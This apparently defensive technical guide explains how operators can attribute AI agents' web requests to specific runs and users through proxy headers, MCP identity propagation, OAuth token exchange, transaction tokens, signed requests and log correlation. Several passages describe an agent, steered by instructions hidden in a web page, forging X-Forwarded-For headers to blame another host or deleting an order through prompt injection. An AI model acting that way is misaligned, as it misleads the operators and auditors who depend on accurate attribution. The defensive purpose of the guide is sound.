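The client that sends a request can change these fields, and so can anyone who handles the request on its way to the server. If R3 can run a command-line tool such as curl, it needs no special access to send a request that already contains `X-Forwarded-For: 10.0.4.11`, the address of R1's host. Someone could tell it to do so through an instruction hidden in a web page.

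A header containing a forged address may look exactly like a genuine one. Datadog Security Labs' *Challenges with IP spoofing in cloud environments* gives an example in which the application server would receive the same list of addresses in two different cases. In one, a client at 103.0.113.165 sent a request through two proxies. In the other, an attacker at 60.91.3.17 wrote 103.0.113.165 into the header and sent the request through a single proxy, and the machine at 103.0.113.165 was never involved.

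What the server can do is begin with the address it knows to be true, that of the machine at the other end of its own connection, and work backwards. Suppose that api.example.com has a reverse proxy of its own at 198.51.100.7, which passes requests to an application server from the internal address 172.16.0.5. R3 has put the false entry for R1's host into its request, and the gateway and the reverse proxy have each added one. The application server receives:

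```
X-Forwarded-For: 10.0.4.11, 10.0.4.12, 203.0.113.10
```

It reads the list from right to left:

1. The connection comes from 172.16.0.5, which is the service's own reverse proxy. The server can therefore believe the last entry, which that proxy added.
2. The last entry, 203.0.113.10, is the address that connected to the reverse proxy. If the service has no reason to trust whoever runs that machine, it stops here and treats 203.0.113.10 as the client.
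3. If the service knows that 203.0.113.10 is the operator's gateway and trusts it, it can also believe the entry the gateway added, 10.0.4.12.
4. The service knows of no proxy at 10.0.4.12, so it stops. The remaining entry, 10.0.4.11, came from that host and could be anything.

Safir's *Handling X-Forwarded-* headers*, the documentation of a library for web services, gives the same rule, which is to start at the right and take the first address that isn't a trusted proxy. Squid's *follow_x_forwarded_for* describes a similar backward reading, in which Squid moves on to the next entry only while its configuration allows the current one. Most outside services have no arrangement with the operator, so they would stop at step 2 with the egress address they already had. They can still log the whole header as a lead but have no grounds for relying on the rest of it.

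Some software counts entries from the right instead of checking each address, so the count must match the real number of proxies. In the example, a server records 203.0.113.10 if it counts one entry and 10.0.4.12 if it counts two. If it counts three, it records 10.0.4.11, and R3's request is wrongly attributed to R1's host.

A count that is too low causes a less noticeable failure. Cratis' *Trusted proxies*, the documentation of an application framework, describes a site with two proxies and a count of one. The software then records the inner load balancer's address for every user, which makes the audit trail useless. According to the same page, an earlier version trusted the leftmost entry, whereas the newer one follows the count. After an upgrade, the address field in the audit log looks the same but has a different meaning, so an auditor who compares entries from before and after needs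 to know the date of the upgrade.

Private addresses can cause another error. Envoy can take a list of trusted address ranges, and if every entry in the header falls within them, it uses the leftmost. A service whose own proxies have addresses beginning with 10 might list that whole range. If the service also trusted the operator's gateway, Envoy would use 10.0.4.11, the entry R3 made up.

A service can misread even an accurate header. By default, Envoy treats a request as internal if X-Forwarded-For contains exactly one address and that address is private. The gateway's header, `X-Forwarded-For: 10.0.4.12`, meets both conditions, so a service running Envoy at its edge with this default would classify a call from another company as one from its own network. Envoy's documentation recommends a different setting for internet-facing proxies, and that setting prevents this error.

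### Removing what the agent supplies

Because of these problems, the gateway must delete or overwrite any identity headers the agent supplied before adding its own. *Client-Cert HTTP Header Field* (Campbell and Bishop, 2023) states this requirement most clearly, though for a reverse proxy that checks a client's certificate and passes it in a header to the server behind it. The proxy must remove or overwrite any copy of that header in the incoming request, and the server must accept the header only from a proxy it trusts. Forward proxies are not allowed to add this header, so the example's gateway could not use it for R3. The same reasoning applies to the headers the gateway can use, because a server that relies on a header as coming from the proxy must be able to rule out that the client wrote it.

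Campbell and Bishop warn that a proxy which omits this step does not "fail safe". Legitimate requests still work, and the administrator sees no error when forged ones work too. A test therefore has to include a forged header. The operator can have an agent send a false X-Forwarded-For to a server the operator controls and check whether the false value arrives.

Following the rule for X-Forwarded-For means replacing the list instead of adding to it. http.dev's *X-Forwarded-For* recommends this for the outermost reverse proxy when the source is untrusted, and an agent that outsiders can steer through the text it reads is an untrusted source. Squid's "truncate" setting does this. If the operator has other proxies between the agents and the gateway, the gateway can keep the entries those proxies added, provided they removed the agents' own. Logging a forged value before deleting it is also worthwhile,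 because an investigator would want to know that an agent named another host in its request.

Stripping headers only at the outer edge doesn't stop internal programs, such as R2 and R3, from forging them. Envoy, for example, removes a field that names the calling service from external requests but keeps it on internal ones. Its documentation calls the field a hint for this reason.

### What the service could do with 10.0.4.12

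Suppose the gateway replaces R3's false entry with the true one, and the service trusts the gateway and logs 10.0.4.12. This address is private, so thousands of unrelated networks may use it at the same time. The service can't look up its owner in a public register or send anything to it. It can only give the address to the operator, whom it must already have identified by other means.

The operator learns which host sent the DELETE but, as with a direct call, still has to choose between R2 and R3. The port in the Forwarded header, 40112, can distinguish them if the host recorded which one was using that port. Petersson and Nilsson similarly allow the header to include a port to distinguish machines that share an address behind NAT. X-Forwarded-For normally contains no port. If each agent runs in a container with its own address, the restored address may distinguish R2 from R3, but only while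 both are running.

Even a correctly restored address would not reliably identify the agent. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026), which sets out research problems for networks that treat agents as participants, points out that several agents may share a device and one agent may use several devices and connections at once. An identity tied to an IP address would therefore depend on where the agent was running. If R3 moved to another host halfway through Chen's request, its calls would arrive under two addresses, and a service that grouped calls by address would treat R3 as two clients. The paper calls for identities that separate the agent from its running instance, but leaves open how much of this information should be visible to the network and how much should stay within applications and security systems.

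*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a case similar to the order example, except that the shared address hides which machine answered instead of which agent asked. Several agents query a database that runs on a group of machines behind a load balancer, a server that distributes the queries among them. The agents use one address for the whole group, and the logs contain that address instead of the machine that answered. If investigators later find that an attacker controlled one of the machines and used it to feed agents false data, they can't tell which agents received that data.

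Nguyen and colleagues list this threat but do not show how often a shared address has defeated an investigation, or whether it ever has. They had a generative AI model draft about 1,700 candidate threats from descriptions of multi-agent systems, and a certified specialist reviewed the results for plausibility. The numbers in their study are scores for how well 16 security frameworks cover the resulting 193 main threats.

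Another entry in their list, closer to the problem of R2 and R3, describes twenty agents that log in to a database with the same password. One of them runs a suspicious query on salary data. The database logs only the shared account, so an auditor cannot tell whether the HR assistant, the analyst or the payroll agent sent the query. A correct source address would help only if the three agents ran on different hosts.

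## How can a gateway tell the destination who is acting, and for whom?

The credential in a request usually reveals more about the caller than the source address does. But if the gateway adds the same API key to every agent's requests, the destination's account log is no more informative than its address log. For the destination to distinguish R1, R2 and R3, the gateway or the agent must send something that differs between agents or users, and the destination must check and log it.

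### One credential for every agent

Gurnani's *Multi-User MCP in Production* describes how companies end up with agents that share credentials. A team setting up its first MCP servers takes the quickest route and creates one token each for the ticket system Jira, the chat service Slack and the code host GitHub. Every agent uses these tokens, regardless of who started it. Jira then displays all the agents' comments under the service account's name. The agents can also reach Slack channels that the engineer who started them has not joined, because Slack applies the shared account's permissions. The team may not notice these problems because no call fails.

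Gurnani separates two questions that operators often confuse: whether the gateway trusts the incoming request, and whose name the tool behind the gateway receives. An operator can require every employee to log in to the gateway and still forward every call under the same name.

Salesforce, which sells a gateway for agents, describes the same loss as the default when agents call each other or outside services. Most of these calls use an API key or client credentials, a login that belongs to a program and not to a user. Another vendor, Portkey, says in its documentation that without identity forwarding, requests to an MCP server appear to come from Portkey and not from individual users. Both companies sell a remedy, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as widespread, and neither gives figures for how common it is.

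A shared credential does no harm where a service treats all users alike, as a public weather service does. An agent that files summary tickets every night on the company's behalf should have its own account with narrow permissions. The account then identifies the agent in the log, which doesn't need to name a user because the agent wasn't acting for one.

### The gap in IBM's gateway

According to IBM's *End-User Identity Propagation*, a design record dated 17 February 2026, IBM's own MCP gateway authenticated each incoming request and extracted the user's email address, teams, roles and administrator status. It forwarded none of this to the MCP servers behind it, so those servers could neither apply each user's permissions nor record who had made a call. The gateway's own audit records also lacked the login method and any information about who was acting for whom. IBM called fixing this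 a blocking requirement for deployments in which several customers or teams share a gateway.

IBM's fix collects the user's details in one structure and forwards them in HTTP headers, in the `_meta` field of the MCP message, or in both. `_meta` is the part of an MCP message that holds information about the call, separate from the tool's arguments. For R3's call, the headers described in IBM's *Identity Propagation*, the guide to the feature, could look like this:

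```
X-Forwarded-User-Id: chen@operator.example
X-Forwarded-User-Groups: support
X-Forwarded-User-Auth-Method: sso
X-Forwarded-User-Service-Account: order-agent
X-Forwarded-User-Delegation-Chain: order-agent>chen
```

These fields identify the principal and, if the operator fills in the service account, the agent product. No standard header identifies the agent run or the originating request, so R2 and R3 would send the same values if both were working for Chen. The headers also stop at the MCP server, so the order service still receives only the service key unless the server's developer adds Chen's name to the web request it sends.

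IBM left identity forwarding to MCP servers off by default so that existing deployments would behave as before. Administrators may therefore forget to turn it on. According to the same record, the gateway's plug-ins previously received the user's identity only if an administrator turned on a similar switch, which IBM removed because "most deployments forget to enable" it.

Signing is a separate option, also off by default. The gateway computes a code (an HMAC) from the identity fields and a secret it shares with the MCP server. The server repeats the calculation to check that the fields came from the gateway unchanged. Because the server can also produce valid codes, the code cannot prove to a third party which of the two wrote the fields. The code does not cover the tool call, so someone who copied Chen's signed headers could attach them to a different call. If the operator sets no separate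 secret, the gateway uses its general token secret, which would be unwise to share with other servers.

Portkey offers a stronger form. Its gateway can put the user's details into a JSON Web Token (JWT), a digitally signed set of named values. Only the gateway holds the private key used to sign the token. MCP servers check the signature with the matching public key, so they can verify tokens but not create them. Each token lasts five minutes by default. Portkey stores signed tokens and reuses them for the same user, so several of Chen's calls may carry the same token, which means it can't identify a single request.

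IBM considered forwarding the user's original token but rejected the idea because MCP servers would then hold tokens that work at the gateway. Gurnani recommends a variant for services inside the company's trust perimeter. Envoy AI Gateway, which is built on the Envoy proxy, creates a new request for every call and forwards only the client headers that an administrator has listed for that server. AWS likewise forwards only the headers an operator has approved. If an administrator lists the header that holds each engineer's personal Jira token, Jira receives that token and attributes the comment to the engineer, but its log doesn't show whether the engineer or an agent wrote it. The agent's software must also hold the token, and could leak it.

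### What an MCP request contains about its caller

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 removes the opening handshake and the session identifier, and each request now carries the protocol version, the client's identity and its capabilities in `_meta` (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the example in the project's announcement, the client's identity is a name and a version, "my-app" and "1.0".

These fields describe a program, so R1, R2 and R3, which run the same software, would all send the same name and version. So would a sub-agent that used the same client. The client also chooses the values. If the call passes through an MCP gateway, the MCP server may receive the gateway's name instead of the client's.

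Clients are not required to identify themselves. In its list of changes, the Model Context Protocol project says only that they "SHOULD", which in technical standards means a recommendation that allows exceptions. *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the project's notes for developers who use its TypeScript library, describes the identification field as "demoted to SHOULD". The library also keeps using the older protocol until a developer chooses the new one.

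Nwodo and Garg (2026) note that when sessions are removed, systems that relied on the connection's state for context about the caller have to send that context with each request. This creates work for operators but helps auditing, because a log entry for one request no longer depends on an earlier entry for the handshake.

### Token exchange: the user and the agent in one token

OAuth is the common framework by which a service lets a program act for a user with a token instead of the user's password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to swap one token for another that is suitable for a particular destination. For order 4711 it could work as follows:

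1. Chen logs in to the operator's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and receives a token that identifies Chen. R3 receives a token of its own when it starts.
2. Before the DELETE, the gateway sends both tokens to the authorization server. Chen's is the `subject_token`, R3's is the `actor_token`, and the request specifies api.example.com as the destination.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens. Chen's may contain a `may_act` field that states who is allowed to act for Chen.
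4. The server issues a new token, and the gateway adds it to the DELETE.

Decoded, the new token could contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.operator.example",
  "aud": "https://api.example.com",
  "exp": 1796133840,
  "scope": "orders.delete",
  "sub": "chen@operator.example",
  "act": { "sub": "order-agent/run/R3" }
}
```

`iss` is the issuer, `aud` the intended recipient, `exp` the expiry time in seconds since 1970 and `scope` the permission. `sub` identifies the user and `act` the agent. If R3 started a sub-agent, R3-a, which made the call, the last line would become `"act": {"sub": "R3-a", "act": {"sub": "R3"}}`, with the current actor on the outside and earlier ones nested within. The standard allows a service to base its decision only on the user and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information, which auditors can still use.

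If the gateway sends Chen's token without an `actor_token`, the new token identifies only Chen, and the service cannot tell R3 from Chen. The standard calls this impersonation. It can be worse for attribution than a shared key, because the log looks complete but records the agent's action as Chen's own. Even if the gateway sends both tokens, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token contains `act`.

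The operator also decides what `act` contains. Jones and colleagues' examples use an administrator's address and the web addresses of two services. The token above identifies a run only because the authorization server gave R3 its own identity. Many operators will find it simpler to register the agent product once, and R1, R2 and R3 would then share one `act` value. The token has no standard field for the originating request, and R3 could use one token for several requests until it expired.

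Token exchange works through a tunnel if R3 obtains the new token and sends it inside the encrypted connection. R3 could then leak the token, but it is valid only briefly and for one service. For the gateway to add the token instead, it has to terminate TLS. In both cases the signing key stays with the authorization server.

The harder condition is that api.example.com must trust that server. Jones and colleagues set no rules for such trust. Salesforce gives the example of a fictional finance app that asks a bank to transfer money. The bank has no relationship with the app's login provider, so it has no basis for trusting the app's token. In Salesforce's design, the gateway interrupts the task and has the user log in to the bank directly. This works only while the user is present. Gurnani notes that an agent that starts at three in the morning has no browser and nobody to approve a login.

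The IETF published token exchange as a Proposed Standard in January 2020, and software support is growing. Salesforce's gateway performs the exchange at each step between agents, and IBM included token exchange in the February fix. Gurnani describes support in Envoy AI Gateway as under review. Auth0, a company that runs authorization servers for other firms, logs an agent identifier when it issues a token for an agent, including through an exchange on a user's behalf, so the operator has a record even if the destination ignores `act`. These examples don't show how many outside services accept such tokens.

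Services that do accept them may not always find the agent in the same field. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's proposal to the IETF, that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent actors and that operators use their own conventions instead. Under the proposal, `client_id` would always identify the registered software, `sub` the principal who gave permission, and `act.sub` the actor using that permission.

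### Transaction tokens: the context of one request

Token exchange produces a token for one destination. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a short-lived signed JWT that accompanies one request through all the operator's internal services. Each service checks the token and passes it on unchanged.

Chen's request reaches the operator's public entry point together with Chen's login token. The entry point sends that token to a transaction token service, which returns a new one:

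```
{
  "aud": "operator.example",
  "iat": 1796133720,
  "exp": 1796133900,
  "txn": "c41f7a52-0b6e-4d39-9a17-5e2f80d3b6c4",
  "sub": "chen",
  "req_wl": "frontend.operator.example",
  "scope": "orders.refund",
  "tctx": { "action": "refund", "order": "4711" }
}
```

The entry point passes this to R3, which includes it in the `Txn-Token` header on every internal call. `txn` uniquely identifies the transaction. If the entry point, R3 and the gateway all log it, an auditor can find every internal step of Chen's request.

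`tctx` contains details of the request that must not change on the way. In this invented case, Chen asked for a refund, so a gateway that received the token with a DELETE could detect the mismatch and block the call. This is easy when Chen fills in a form, but if Chen types a sentence to an agent, a program must first turn it into an action and an order number, and that program can make mistakes too.

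The token identifies the originating request and the principal, but not necessarily the run. `req_wl` identifies the program that requested the token, here the entry point, and R3 would share one `txn` with any sub-agents that worked on Chen's request. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (IETF, 2026), an April version of a proposed extension, added one field for the agent that performs the action and another for the person or system that initiated it. By May, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) described the proposal as working entirely within the base design's existing procedures.

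api.example.com can't use a transaction token, because the Transaction Tokens draft (Tulshibagwale et al.) forbids accepting one outside the trust domain in `aud`, meaning the group of systems under common security policies. The gateway should therefore log `txn` and remove the token before forwarding the request. If R3 uses a CONNECT tunnel, it would have to put the token on the CONNECT request, which the gateway can read, rather than on the encrypted request inside the tunnel. SOCKS5 has no field for the token. When context must reach another organisation, the draft recommends a separate IETF proposal for carrying identity between domains, which the destination would have to support.

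The draft puts a token's lifetime at minutes or less, which is awkward for agents that work for hours. The token service can issue a replacement with the same `txn` and `sub`, but only before the old token expires. An agent that waits overnight for an answer would need a new transaction, and the operator would have to record that the two transactions belong together. The draft also prohibits writing whole tokens to logs, because someone who read the log could reuse a token that was still valid. Services may log a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the token) or the token's contents without the signature.

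By August 2026 the IETF's working group had reached consensus on the draft's eleventh revision and planned to submit it in December for final review. *OAuth Transaction Tokens Best Current Practice* (Raut, 2026), written by an Amazon employee, gives deployment advice, but the working group has not adopted it.

### Signed requests and Web Bot Auth

The third approach needs no login system that both sides trust. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from February 2024, lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web request with a private key. Meunier (2025) introduced two drafts that applied it to automated web traffic, under the name Web Bot Auth. The current version, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, would have R3's request look like this, with line breaks added and the signature shortened:

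```
DELETE /orders/4711 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796133787;
  expires=1796133847;keyid="poqk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:YWdl...:
```

`Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers: the method (DELETE), the host, the path and the sender's web address. The service fetches the public keys published at that address, selects the one that matches `keyid` and checks the signature. It can then log the web address as a verified identifier. The check doesn't depend on the gateway's IP address or on any earlier contact between the two companies.

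A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at agents.operator.example signed the covered parts. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They exclude delegation and the authentication of human users from the protocol.

How much the signature proves about the DELETE depends on what it covers. The protocol requires it to cover only the sender's address and either the host or the full target address. A signature that covers only the sender's address and the host remains valid with any method, path and body until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Someone who copied the signature from R1's request to read an order could attach it to a DELETE for another order. An operator who wants signatures to support attribution should therefore cover the method and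 path, make signatures expire within a minute or so, and add a signed digest of the body when the body matters.

A service can also misattribute a request if it looks up keys by `keyid` alone. It may verify the request with a key it learned from one address, then attribute the request to a different address that the sender wrote in the header. The party at the second address could not detect or stop this, so the draft requires services to look up the address and the key together.

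A signature can identify an agent product without identifying which run of it sent a request. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys for agents they want to distinguish, but they mean different kinds of agent, such as a news aggregator and a crawler. An operator could create a key for every run, but would then have to publish thousands of short-lived keys. The protocol also permits an operator to keep one key and add a signed header that contains a run identifier.

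Choosing who signs involves the same tradeoff as with tokens. If R3 signs, the signature passes through a tunnel unchanged, but every host that runs agents needs a private key, and a hidden instruction could get an agent to sign something harmful. If only the gateway signs, it must terminate TLS, and the signature shows only that the request came from the gateway. Both can also sign. In the draft's example, a remote browser forwards a request from a user's agent and signs over the agent's signature. This records that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act. If a gateway changes the path or any other part of the request that R3's signature covers, the signature becomes invalid, but the gateway can still add an API key in a header the signature doesn't cover.

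Web Bot Auth is at an earlier stage than transaction tokens. On 1 September 2026 it was a working-group draft with authors from Cloudflare and Google. The draft lists about a dozen implementations, including modules for the Apache and Caddy web servers, but most of the implementations were written for older versions of the draft. It gives no count of websites that check signatures and notes that most web requests are unsigned.

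### What each mechanism requires

| Mechanism | Level of attribution | Does it reach the destination through a tunnel? | Who holds the key or secret | What the destination must support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | Operator | Yes, if the agent holds the key | Gateway, or every agent | Nothing new |
| Identity headers or `_meta` | Principal, sometimes agent product | No, because the gateway must write them | Gateway; with IBM's signing, the receiver too | Reading, checking and logging the fields |
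| Exchanged token with `act` | Principal, plus the agent product, run or sub-agent that the operator registers | Yes, if the agent sends the token | Authorization server | Trust in that server; logging `sub` and `act` |
| Transaction token | Originating request and principal | No; it is valid only inside the operator's domain | Transaction token service | Not applicable |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Operator or agent product | Yes, if the agent signs | Agent's host or gateway | Fetching keys, checking signatures, logging the address |

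An operator can combine these methods, using a transaction token to link Chen's request to the gateway's log, an exchanged token to identify Chen and R3 to a service that trusts the operator's login system, and a signature to identify the operator to other services.

All these checks would also succeed if R3 had deleted the order because of an instruction in a document it opened. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which an agent follows untrusted text using the authority of the person who started the task. A token naming Chen and R3 proves that R3 held Chen's authority at 14:03:07, but not that Chen wanted the deletion.

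### How much should the destination learn?

If every request identified the user and the agent, services could track people across the web. Chen may use the same assistant for a health insurer, a bank and the order service. If all three received `chen@operator.example`, they or a company that bought their data could combine their records. Some tracking could happen without any exchange of data, because Meunier and Major allow a proxy in front of many websites to check signatures for all of them. The company that runs the proxy would see the same identifiers at each site.

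Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person makes that person trackable, and they advise against long-lived identifiers and against signing information that links activity in different contexts. Their protocol assumes that agents want to identify themselves, and they suggest that agents that don't should use something else. They also say that a missing signature is no evidence against the sender, but they let each website decide how to treat unsigned requests. If many sites refused such requests, agents would have little choice but to identify themselves.

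IBM's headers can also leak a user's groups, roles and administrator status, which would help an attacker choose a target. IBM lets the operator limit the attributes for each server. Salesforce objects to sending user tokens to services that don't need them, such as a source of public market data, because each extra recipient gives attackers another place to steal them from.

The usual reply is that the destination needs a way to refer to the agent and the user but does not need to know who they are. Jones and colleagues allow a token to represent a pseudonymous user. The operator could generate random values for Chen and R3 and put only those into the token or a signed header. They would work like the obfuscated identifiers in the Forwarded header, but stand for a user and an agent run instead of a connection:

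```
"sub": "u-8d41c7",
"act": { "sub": "run-5c0e9b27" }
```

If the order service later complains, it quotes `run-5c0e9b27`, and the operator looks up the run and the user in its own log.

The lifetime of the value determines what the service can do with it. With one value per run, the service can find everything R3 did there and block R3 without blocking R1 and R2. With a new value for each request, the service cannot link requests by itself and must ask the operator about each entry. A value that stays the same for one user at one service, but differs between services, lets the service limit a troublesome user without letting it match that user's records with the bank's. Random values give little privacy if the request itself contains Chen's name and delivery address.

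This arrangement hides Chen's identity from the service but leaves the service dependent on the operator to learn it. If the operator deletes its log, refuses to answer or gives a false answer, the service has only a random string. A pseudonym would protect little in a bank transfer, because the bank already knows its customer and has good reason to require a login in that customer's name. A public web page may not need even a per-run value. Salesforce's and IBM's gateways both let an operator choose different identity settings for different services.

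## How is a gateway record matched to one agent run and one request?

If the order service reports a problem with the deletion, the operator has to trace a line in the service's log to R3 and then to Chen. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Each can log only its own part, so the operator has to join several logs by finding values that appear in more than one of them.

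### The four logs

Four programs log part of the DELETE: the application in which Chen made the request, the agent runtime (the harness and the software that starts runs), the gateway and the destination. If the gateway terminates TLS and every party logs well, their entries could look like this, with long identifiers shortened:

```
application  14:02:00.118  user=chen  request=c41f7a52  run=R3
runtime      14:03:07.204  run=R3  request=c41f7a52  call=17
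             tool=delete_order  order=4711  from=10.0.4.12:40112
gateway      14:03:07.231  login=R3  request=c41f7a52
             from=10.0.4.12:40112  out=203.0.113.10:51734
             DELETE api.example.com/orders/4711  204
destination  14:03:07  peer=203.0.113.10:51734  account=operator-17
             DELETE /orders/4711  204
```

An auditor traces the records back from the destination. The peer address and port in the destination's record match the gateway's outgoing connection. The login, request identifier and internal port in the gateway's record match the runtime's entry for tool call 17, and the request identifier links that entry to Chen.

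| Log | Fields it needs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Time, user, request identifier, run started | Who asked, and for what |
| Runtime | Time, run, parent run if any, request identifier, tool call, local address and port | Which call the run made, and for which request |
| Gateway | Time, authenticated login, request identifier, addresses and ports of both connections, method, path, result | The link between the internal and the external connection |
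| Destination | Time, peer address and port, account, method, path, result, any identifier it received | What the service did |

One missing value can prevent the auditor from completing the trace. If the application doesn't log the request identifier, the auditor can trace the call to R3 but not to Chen, unless R3 served only Chen. Sometimes one log can substitute for another. If a SOCKS gateway correctly reports its outgoing port and the runtime logs it, the auditor can match the runtime's entry directly with the destination's.

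### Matching by time alone

Operators without a shared identifier often have to start by comparing timestamps. Suppose the gateway sends the order service 40 calls a second, 1% of them DELETEs. Both logs record the time in whole seconds, and the two clocks may differ by up to 2 seconds in either direction. An entry for 14:03:07 in the agent's log covers everything up to 14:03:08, so by the gateway's clock the call could have happened at any time from 14:03:05 to 14:03:10. In those 5 seconds the auditor can expect 200 other calls, including 2 other DELETEs.

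If calls arrive independently, the number of other DELETEs follows a Poisson distribution with average λ, and the probability that there are none is e^−λ. For λ = 2 this is about 14%, so the auditor has more than one candidate about 86% of the time. Across all cases, an auditor who picked a candidate at random would be right with probability (1 − e^−λ)/λ, which is about 43% for λ = 2.

If both sides log the source port of the gateway's connection, the auditor can exclude calls on other connections. With traffic spread evenly over 20 connections, λ falls from 2 to 0.1. The window also shrinks to 1 second if the gateway logs fractions of a second and the auditor knows the exact difference between the clocks.

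| Information used | Other DELETEs expected (λ) | Probability that the true DELETE is the only candidate | Probability that a random pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 14% | 43% |
| Time, clock difference removed | 0.4 | 67% | 82% |
| Time and port | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| Time and port, clock difference removed | 0.02 | 98% | 99% |
| Identifier unique to the call | 0 | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the auditor can't compare paths. If the gateway logs paths, the order number is usually enough to identify the matching call, because few DELETEs concern order 4711. Paths help much less when many calls share the same one, as with an MCP server that receives every tool call at `/mcp`. A tunnelling gateway can't tell a DELETE from any other call, so all 200 calls remain candidates.

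### Logging the source port

*Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011), an IETF statement of best practice, recommends that servers that log incoming addresses also log the source port and the time, accurate to the second and taken from a traceable source such as a network time server. It recommends UTC because a time zone can get lost as a report passes between organisations. Servers need to log the time as well as the port because some address-sharing devices reuse a port almost immediately and others wait several minutes, so the same port can belong to different users at different times.

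The advice was meant for addresses that internet providers share among customers, where the provider records which customer used which port. An agent operator's gateway is in the provider's position, and Durand and colleagues' recommendations don't cover the provider's logging. The operator must therefore make sure the gateway logs its own outgoing port for every call. The gateway should also log times to a fraction of a second, since the example has 40 calls in a single second.

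Seven years later, few servers followed the advice to log source ports. O'Reilly (2018) checked the documentation of 16 common server packages for *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, an IETF draft that has since expired. Thirteen could log the source port, 11 of them without verbose or debug logging, but only OpenSSH included it in a default log format. The web servers Apache and nginx needed a change to their settings. Storage is rarely the obstacle, because the port takes about six bytes per entry where a server can add it to its log format. O'Reilly blames a lack of awareness and the risk of breaking tools that expect the old format. Vendors may have changed their defaults since 2018, so an operator should ask the providers of important services what they log before anything goes wrong.

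A service that logs ports may still log the wrong one if its own reverse proxy ends the connection from the gateway and opens another to the application server. The application server then sees an internal port, which the operator can't match to a gateway record. The service can avoid this by logging at the reverse proxy or by passing on the original port in the Forwarded header.

Clock errors are easier to repair. O'Reilly notes that a server's clock doesn't have to match a global standard as long as it is consistent, because investigators can measure the offset afterwards and correct for it. This correction doesn't work if the clock drifted or somebody reset it between the event and the measurement.

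### How real traffic changes the odds

Agents often send calls in bursts, which violates the assumption of independence. Suppose all DELETEs come from clean-up jobs that each send ten at once. The average is still 2 in 5 seconds, but the auditor now always finds at least ten candidates and can't identify the particular call. Identifying the run becomes easier, because all ten calls in a burst come from the same run. On average, only 0.2 other jobs fall in the window, so the probability that every candidate belongs to one run is e^−0.2, or about 82%.

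Retries produce several entries for one intended action. If a connection fails before the reply arrives, software may automatically resend a DELETE, because the HTTP standard says that repeating it has the same intended effect as sending it once. The service may have received one copy or both. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a client whose response stream breaks to resend its request with a new request identifier, so an auditor who matches the protocol's entries by that identifier will see two calls that seem unrelated.

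A repeated MCP call may also be normal. In the July 2026 revision, a server that needs more information from the user answers a call with a question, and the client then repeats the call with the answer. If the `delete_order` tool asks Chen for confirmation, the gateway logs two calls to it, but only the second deletes the order. To link the two calls, the server has to put its own identifier in a field that the client sends back.

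Caching has the opposite effect, because a read that the gateway answers from its cache leaves no matching record downstream. The same MCP revision requires servers to state how long a client may reuse lists and resources and whether a shared intermediary may cache them. A missing entry at the MCP server therefore does not show that R3 invented the call. Operators can avoid this confusion by having the gateway mark cached responses.

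Ports are less useful when connections are reused, because a port identifies only the connection, which may carry calls from several runs over hours. Traffic is also rarely spread evenly across connections. If one of the 20 connections carried half the traffic, the expected number of competing matches for a DELETE on that connection would be 1 instead of 0.1, and the probability of a unique match would fall from 90% to 37%.

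HTTP/2 can send many requests over one connection at once (multiplexing). If the gateway puts all its traffic on a single HTTP/2 connection, every call has the same source port and the probability returns to 14%. HTTP/2 numbers the requests within a connection, so two parties that both logged the number could still match the requests.

### A trace identifier that travels with the request

An identifier passed from one program to the next avoids these problems. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the main standards body for the web, defines a format for following one operation through many programs. R3's request to the gateway would contain this header:

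```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

It has four parts, separated by hyphens:

| Part | Length | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | 1 byte | Version of the format |
| `4bf92f35...` | 16 bytes | Trace identifier, shared by everything that Chen's request sets off |
| `b7ad6b71...` | 8 bytes | Identifier of the caller's current operation |
| `01` | 1 byte | Flags; `01` means that the caller may have recorded this operation |

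Tracing tools call a single operation a span. For order 4711, the identifiers would pass along the chain as follows:

1. The application receives Chen's request, creates the trace identifier and a span identifier, `00f067aa0ba902b7`, and sends both to R3.
2. R3's harness keeps the trace identifier and creates the span `b7ad6b7169203331` for the tool call. It logs the application's span as the parent of the new one and sends the header above.
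3. The gateway keeps the trace identifier, creates the span `b9c7c989f97918e1`, logs R3's span as its parent and puts its own span identifier in the header it sends on.
4. If the service logs the header, its entry contains the trace identifier and the gateway's span.

The auditor can use the trace identifier to find every entry that belongs to Chen's request. The span identifiers show which operation led to which. If R3 sent two DELETEs for Chen, both would have the same trace identifier, so the logs must also include span identifiers to distinguish the calls.

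A call may pass on its identifier and still go unrecorded, because tracing systems often record only a sample, such as one trace in 100, to limit costs. An operator that kept only these traces would have no record of most deletions. The trace and span identifiers should therefore go into an ordinary log entry for every call, or at least for every call that changes something.

W3C prohibits personal data in these headers, so Chen's name belongs in the application's log. An outside service could still use the random trace identifier to group all the calls R3 made for Chen. A gateway can prevent this by starting a new trace for the outgoing request, but it must then log the old and new values together so that the request can still be matched to R3's run.

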